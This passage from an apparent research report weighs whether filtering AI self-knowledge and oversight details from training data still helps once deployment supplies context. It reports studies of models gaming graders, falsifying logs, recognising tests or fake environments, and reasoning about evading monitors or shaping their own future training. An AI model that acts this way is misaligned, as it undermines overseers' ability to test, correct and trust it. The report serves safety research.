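for every combination of p, a and h. Here V is how much of the removed information remains available through a route p, such as web search or stored notes, under a kind of attack or access a, at a time h after the removal. Q measures the abilities the system should keep, and D measures unwanted changes to anything else. The testers set the limits ε, η and κ before they judge the results. With five routes, three kinds of access and four dates, V alone requires 60 measurements. If a test is missing, the claim is unsupported, even if all the others succeeded.

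The dates matter because the system can change while the weights stay the same. Suppose the billing agent passes every test in March, when it has no web access. In April, the company connects it to a search engine and to the engineers' chat archive. The March tests were run on the system without these connections, so the testers have to repeat at least the tests that involve the new routes. The agent's memory needs regular retesting even if nobody changes the product, because it grows with use.

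### What rules and developers' frameworks require

The European Union has rules on this kind of testing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and according to the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways.

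The Act's requirements are mandatory. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, and sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

The part of the Code on testing covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting said in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. According to the chapter, an assessment of a model's risks should include the software around it and the computing power available when it runs, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them.

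The Code makes this more specific in an appendix on bringing out a model's full abilities. Developers who sign it must do at least two things:

- match the skill of the people who might misuse the model
- match the way they expect customers to use it, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools

Expected use includes products that the developer is planning or considering. It also includes existing products that use similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out that its own model could be used similarly. Together, these requirements cover the normal context in the test above and much of the strongest context. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time to test for most risks.

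The Code also sometimes requires retesting when a model's weights haven't changed. A developer must update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and the Code's examples of such grounds include access to additional tools and new integrations into other software. A developer that makes such a change itself must finish the new assessment before releasing it. For this purpose, the Code counts the same model with different tools as a different version.

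The Code lists two of the three capabilities in this report as possible sources of risk: long-horizon planning and a model's ability to reason about itself, including whether it can tell that it is being evaluated. It doesn't list lasting memory, though it does list the ability to learn new tasks. Its examples of safety measures include data filtering, screening of inputs and outputs, and gradual release to vetted users.

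However, the Code doesn't require developers to compare the model with an unrestricted version of it. They have to report the risks with their safety measures in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out. These reports can show that a filtered model is dangerous when it has tools, but not how much the filtering reduced the risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers do in practice with the Code's appendix. It records methods including flexible limits on how much a model can write in hacking tests, and several attempts per question in weapons tests. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example safety framework for an imaginary developer, based largely on the Code. The framework specifies when the developer must test again during development and deployment,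 and requires methods strong enough to avoid underestimating the model.

Both the Code and a framework like METR's apply to the model's developer, which may not know what its customers build. A customer might connect the billing agent to its chat archive without telling the developer, which then wouldn't know to retest for that connection.

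## Is withholding in training worth doing if deployment can undo it?

Withholding is probably still worth doing when the material is narrow and customers rarely need it, as with accounts of how developers monitor their models. It is harder to justify for a subject as broad as biology. The best remaining reason to withhold material is that a model can't use a fact to game its training if it learns the fact only after training has ended. But developers now train models inside the same software that customers use, so models encounter much of the deployment context before release.

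### Why Anthropic decided against filtering for weapons

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company didn't think filtering was the right way to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. He first acknowledged that filtering is attractive because a model that knows little about a dangerous subject can't help with it, even if a user tricks it into ignoring its rules or a thief copies its weights.

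But when Anthropic removed only text directly about these weapons, the effect on its models' abilities was fairly small. Wei expected tools to weaken the effect further, as models do more of their own research and rely less on memory. Broader filtering had mixed results. More work might have improved them, he wrote, but Anthropic would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that its models became much less useful to scientists. Anthropic instead chose to rely on classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new way around them.

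Wei gave no figures, and some readers wondered what had changed since August 2025, when Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that filtering cut above-chance accuracy on hazardous questions by 33%. The two accounts may not conflict. Chen and colleagues measured how much filtering lowered the score of a model without tools. According to one commenter, Anthropic wanted to know whether filtering could keep a model, even with tools, below the level at which the company's safety policy requires stricter protections. That level is very low compared with what leading models can do, so a filter could remove a good deal of knowledge and still leave a model above it.

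O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, wanted more detail before anyone drew conclusions. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, whether its filter was a list of words or something more careful, and what had replaced the removed documents. In his own project, extra text on general biology made up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge, so a company that skipped this step could overestimate how much filtering damages that knowledge. Another reader estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would cost about $20,000, which an AI company can easily afford. Larger tests would cost more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls changes to pretraining data a powerful way to control what models can do, but warns that experiments on them can be expensive and error-prone,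 with slow feedback.

O'Brien also questioned whether broad filtering has to make a product less useful. If only a few scientists need the dangerous knowledge, a company could give them the specialist model described in the previous section and the other 99% of users the filtered one. He stressed that filtering matters most for open-weight models, which have no classifiers as a backup.

O'Brien's later post weakens this argument for filtering. He now thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time on open models but won't hold up as they improve. He wants developers to find ways to stop a model from reasoning about a subject even when text about it is in the model's context, which he thinks requires new science rather than more of the known techniques.

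### What the Moonshot figures add

Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its hacking score from 90.5% to 81%, supports Wei only indirectly. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security material from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and from the practice tasks that followed. The new model is built on the earlier Kimi K3, which had already finished pretraining. Late filtering couldn't remove what K3 had already learned, so the small drop is weak evidence about filtering from the start.

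The test also helped the model by giving it the source code of a program with a known flaw, the finished program and a short hint. The model had three attempts to take control of the program. Moonshot found that nobody had set out to teach the model to hack, and that much of the ability came from security content scattered through general training data. A model that programs well may need little specialist knowledge when it has the source code, which is close to what Wei expected to happen with tools.

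Filtering to prevent misuse is also less effective if an attacker could use another developer's model instead. Constantin reports that, according to Moonshot, DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test. This matters much less when a developer withholds self-knowledge, which concerns only its own model.

### Where Wei leaves room for filtering

In a footnote, Wei wrote that the balance of benefits and drawbacks could be quite different for threats from misaligned models. He wouldn't rule out filtering papers on AI control (methods for limiting the harm a model can do even if it has bad goals) or other subjects with few legitimate uses. Millidge proposed something similar in 2023.

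The less precisely a developer could pick out this material, the more other text it would lose. Tice and colleagues wanted to remove nearly all discussion of AI, so they used keyword rules and accepted many false alarms. The rules flagged 9.30% of their pretraining text and 7.88% of their mid-training text, which they replaced with random documents from the rest of the collection. They consider such rules unsuitable for training a commercial model. A filter for papers on oversight alone should remove far less, but nobody has published the share.

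A commenter gave another reason to treat these threats separately, which is that sabotage and evading a monitor depend on what a model can do without a scaffold, so Wei's point about tools doesn't necessarily apply to them. One likely reason is that a model can't research these things openly. A chemist's assistant can run a hundred searches without attracting attention, but if the billing agent searched for ways past its developer's monitor, the search would appear in its logs. To avoid this, it would have to rely on what it remembered or happened to read while doing something else.

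### Could a capable model work out what is missing?

A reader of *Deep Ignorance* objected that the abilities a model would use to reconstruct a missing idea are the same ones that make it useful, so a developer could prevent this only by damaging the model's general knowledge or reasoning. Another commenter added that people invented every existing weapon without reading about it first, so a sufficiently intelligent model could do the same.

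Others replied that this was plausible but that nobody had shown it happening. There is also some evidence against it. In the experiments by Rathi and Radford, filtering became more effective as models grew, and models that had unlearned famous algorithms failed to reinvent nearly half of them without a hint. However, neither experiment tested the strongest current models, and the objection is about those models and their successors.

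How well reconstruction works should also depend on the kind of knowledge. A model can in theory derive a chemical reaction from general principles, because they determine the answer. But developers choose which of many possible tests to run and what their monitors flag, so a model that has never read about those choices can only guess at them.

A filtered model may still guess that oversight exists. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes versions of o3 that speculated about hidden tests that might run after they submitted their answer to an impossible coding task. OpenAI calls such reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task "metagaming". The guesses were sometimes wrong. For example, a model might correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but then conclude that the test rewards obedience.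 Withholding the details of oversight could therefore make a model worse at evading it, even if the model suspects it exists. But o3 was trained on plenty of text about AI, so its guesses don't show what a filtered model would suspect.

### Is filtering redundant?

One commenter on Wei's statement restated his case as an argument that would defeat even a perfect filter:

1. Suppose that filtering removes every trace of a dangerous subject from the weights and damages nothing else.
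2. The model can still get the information from web search, tools or its own reasoning.
3. To prevent this, the developer must either train the model not to use the information or monitor it while it works.
4. If the developer has a method that does this, it doesn't need the filter.

The last step assumes that the method works on remembered information as well as supplied information. A classifier that screens the model's answers works on both, because it checks the answer itself, wherever the information came from. A list of permitted websites works only on supplied information. It can stop the billing agent from opening a page about its developer's monitors, but that doesn't help if the agent memorised the page in training. Controls on what reaches a model can keep it ignorant only of things it didn't learn in training, so they depend on the filter.

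The argument also assumes a method that works almost perfectly, whereas Wei claims only that classifiers provide a high level of defence. When every safeguard sometimes fails, a second one can still help, and how much it helps depends on whether the two fail in the same cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together about once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide, in which case nine of the safeguards are useless.

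Some invented figures show how this applies to a filter and a classifier. Suppose that a classifier misses 10% of attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and that in 30% of attempts a filtered model can still provide the help, perhaps because the user pasted in the missing documents. Harm requires both to fail:

| What happens when the filter has failed | Classifier misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
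| The classifier does as well as usual | 10% | 3% |
| It does better, because pasted documents give it more to detect | 5% | 1.5% |
| All of its misses fall in these cases | 33% | 10% |

In the last row the filter adds nothing, since the classifier alone would also have failed 10% of the time. This could happen if a developer built both from the same description of the forbidden subject. A document that explains the subject in unfamiliar words would then get past the training filter and, when someone pastes it into a prompt, past the classifier too. But a trick that makes a model ignore its rules doesn't teach it anything, so the filter may still work when such a trick defeats other safeguards.

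The closest experiment is in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering and circuit breaking each made up for a weakness in the other. Combining them helped against a casual attacker but not against one who both retrained the model and supplied it with text. This is a reason to keep both safeguards in a product whose main danger is an accidental leak of information to the model, since a customer who connects a chat archive to the billing agent isn't trying to get around the safeguards.

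Dung and Mai examined seven methods of aligning models and tentatively found that many of the methods' weaknesses overlap. They recommend often favouring a less reliable method that fails in different cases over a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the others. They didn't assess data filtering, but it seems a reasonable candidate because it acts before the model has learned anything, while most other safeguards act afterwards. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that when knowledge has both good and bad uses, developers care more about what a model does than what it knows. But they still consider filtering safer as long as safeguards added after pretraining are so easy to break.

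These results also suggest that filtering is fairly easy to reverse. Most of its effect comes early in training, so a developer who decided that withholding a subject was a mistake could add it back to the finished model at reasonable cost, without training a new one. Doing so would still be expensive for an attacker.

### Is knowledge in the context easier to control?

Even if deployment restores everything withheld in training, the information is then in the model's context rather than its weights. People can read it there, record when the model received it and remove it, as they can with stored notes.

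Withholding self-knowledge in training gives the developer a way to study its effects as well as limit them. Suppose the billing agent behaves unusually well for a week, and engineers find in the logs that it read a page about its developer's tests that Monday. They can run the same tasks again without the page and compare the results. If the agent had learned about the tests in pretraining, the engineers would have no version without that knowledge to compare it with, and they couldn't tell which sessions the knowledge had affected.

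This depends on keeping logs, which some customers who handle confidential data don't allow. OpenAI warns that a model in such a setting may conclude that people are less likely to review its actions later, and behave differently as a result. Information is also harder to withdraw once the agent has copied it into its notes.

Even a complete record of what a model read doesn't show how the model interpreted it. During o3's training, its written reasoning increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was overseeing or grading it, and OpenAI needed extensive manual review to spot them. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, such reasoning appeared in 54.9% of samples late in one stage of training but in 2.7% of samples from the released model. Falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model stopped thinking about oversight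 in this test or only stopped writing about it.

### Why products supply so much context

The people who decide what goes into a model's context usually want to add more. The essay *Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay* argues that a model works better with more information about its surroundings, which is why programmers give coding agents an entire project along with its history. A developer could leave out some of this information, give the model false information or alter its internal activity, but the essay predicts that these measures will be practical mainly in tests and a few special jobs, such as blind review, where the reviewer shouldn't be told whose work it is judging.

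There is some evidence that removing an agent's tools makes it perform worse. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes coding agents whose tools and hooks (code that runs automatically at set points in the agent's work) changed as the model trained. When the researchers removed these tools and hooks but kept the weights the same, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by up to 7.7 percentage points. A company selling a coding agent would be reluctant to give up that performance for a safety benefit its customers can't see.

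Dung and Mai call a loss of this kind a "safety tax", and count unwillingness to accept it as a weakness that many safety methods share. Their extreme example is a proposal to build only AI systems no more capable than those of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but few companies would accept that restriction. A company that won't accept a less useful model also has a reason to drop both a filter and a limit on context, and losing both would be a shared failure of the worst kind in the table above.

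However, commercial pressure isn't equally strong for all information, since developers can leave out how they look for deception without losing sales. This pressure is therefore a much better argument against withholding information about its general situation from a model than against withholding the details of oversight.

### Dangerous during training or after release?

Whether restoring a withheld capability through context defeats the purpose of withholding it depends on when the capability would do harm. Knowledge of weapons does harm when someone uses the model, so a document that supplies this knowledge during use restores the danger. A model that games its training does so while training is still changing its goals, so knowledge supplied after training comes too late to help it.

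Even if a product's prompt restored all the self-knowledge withheld in training, the delay would have served its main purpose, because the model would have lacked that knowledge until after release.

The delay helps less against a bad goal that training missed, since the prompt can still help the model work out when people are watching. So a developer needs to know which danger it is trying to prevent before it can interpret a test. If the danger is that the model will evade oversight after release, the relevant score is the one it gets in the product, but if the danger is that it will game training, the relevant score is the one it gets with the prompts, tools and notes it had during training. Developers don't appear to report that second score.

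### How deployment context gets into training

The timing argument is weaker for agents, because they are less and less often trained in isolation before being put into products. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, and they want the model to practise in realistic conditions.

Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that the company's Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness", meaning the instructions and tools that surround them in the coding product. The models learn to use their tools, summarise long conversations and recover from failures during training. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes general-purpose software for this kind of training, in which the agent program that customers will use runs the training tasks. With about 6,000 training examples,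 it raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on a test of fixing software bugs from 41.8% to 56.4%. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) trains a model inside a finished coding agent, including the parts that store memories between sessions and condense old conversations, which simpler training setups leave out.

A gain of almost 15 points explains why developers do this. But if the product's system prompt contains the model's name, its maker and a description of automated checks, this practice also means the model may read those details on every training task. Filtering the pretraining text would not prevent that.

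A model can also retain some of what it reads during training after the text is removed. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, the researchers gave models different kinds of written guidance during reinforcement learning, then tested them without it. The kind of guidance they had trained with still affected their performance, which suggests that the models had absorbed some of its content into their weights. The guidance was about programming, so we can only infer that the same applies to self-knowledge, but a model that practised thousands of tasks with a prompt about how it is monitored might well remember some of it.

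In some products, training has no clear end. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, trains its Composer model on real user sessions and produces a new version every five hours. A fact the model reads in a customer's files in the morning could be in the sessions used to update its weights that same day.

A developer could remove revealing details from its training setup to keep the model ignorant, but the more it removes, the less the setup resembles a real product, and the easier it may be for the model to recognise that it is in training. Federico Cassano of Cursor, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, said that a model can sometimes tell a fake training environment from a real user's computer, and that it then tries tricks to earn a better score. Cursor makes its environments as realistic as possible partly for this reason.

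Deployment can also undo withholding more slowly, through published text. When a released model does something notable, people write about it, and the next model may train on what they wrote. O'Brien points out that without filtering, future models will learn from detailed analyses of a recent incident involving OpenAI, though he is unsure how much this would help a misaligned model. A participant in the same discussion had worried that his own comment might give a model ideas. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues more generally that the behaviour developers choose for present models will have a large influence on later ones. This is a reason to filter, since a developer can remove the new documents before the next training run, but the developer has to update the filter with each release.

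Reinforcement learning may also make a model aware of oversight that nobody has described to it. OpenAI studied a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve its abilities. During that stage, the share of answers on alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it wasn't training on those tests. Metagaming, the broader habit of reasoning about how it is tested or graded, also increased. Longer reasoning didn't explain this, because the increase also appeared on tasks where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. OpenAI suspects that thinking about how a task is graded helps a model get high scores. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations.

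*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes a model that sometimes reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would shape later models, even in tasks that didn't mention training. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning came from reinforcement learning, and they want researchers to look for it throughout training, not only in the finished model.

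Both results leave open whether filtering would have made a difference, because neither model's developer is known to have removed text about AI training beforehand. A model that had never read about graders or safety tests might take longer to start reasoning about them, or might reason about them more vaguely. Researchers could test this by giving a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same reinforcement learning and checking both at regular intervals. The models of Tice and colleagues would be an obvious choice, but they were too weak to work as agents, so the experiment would need a larger pair.
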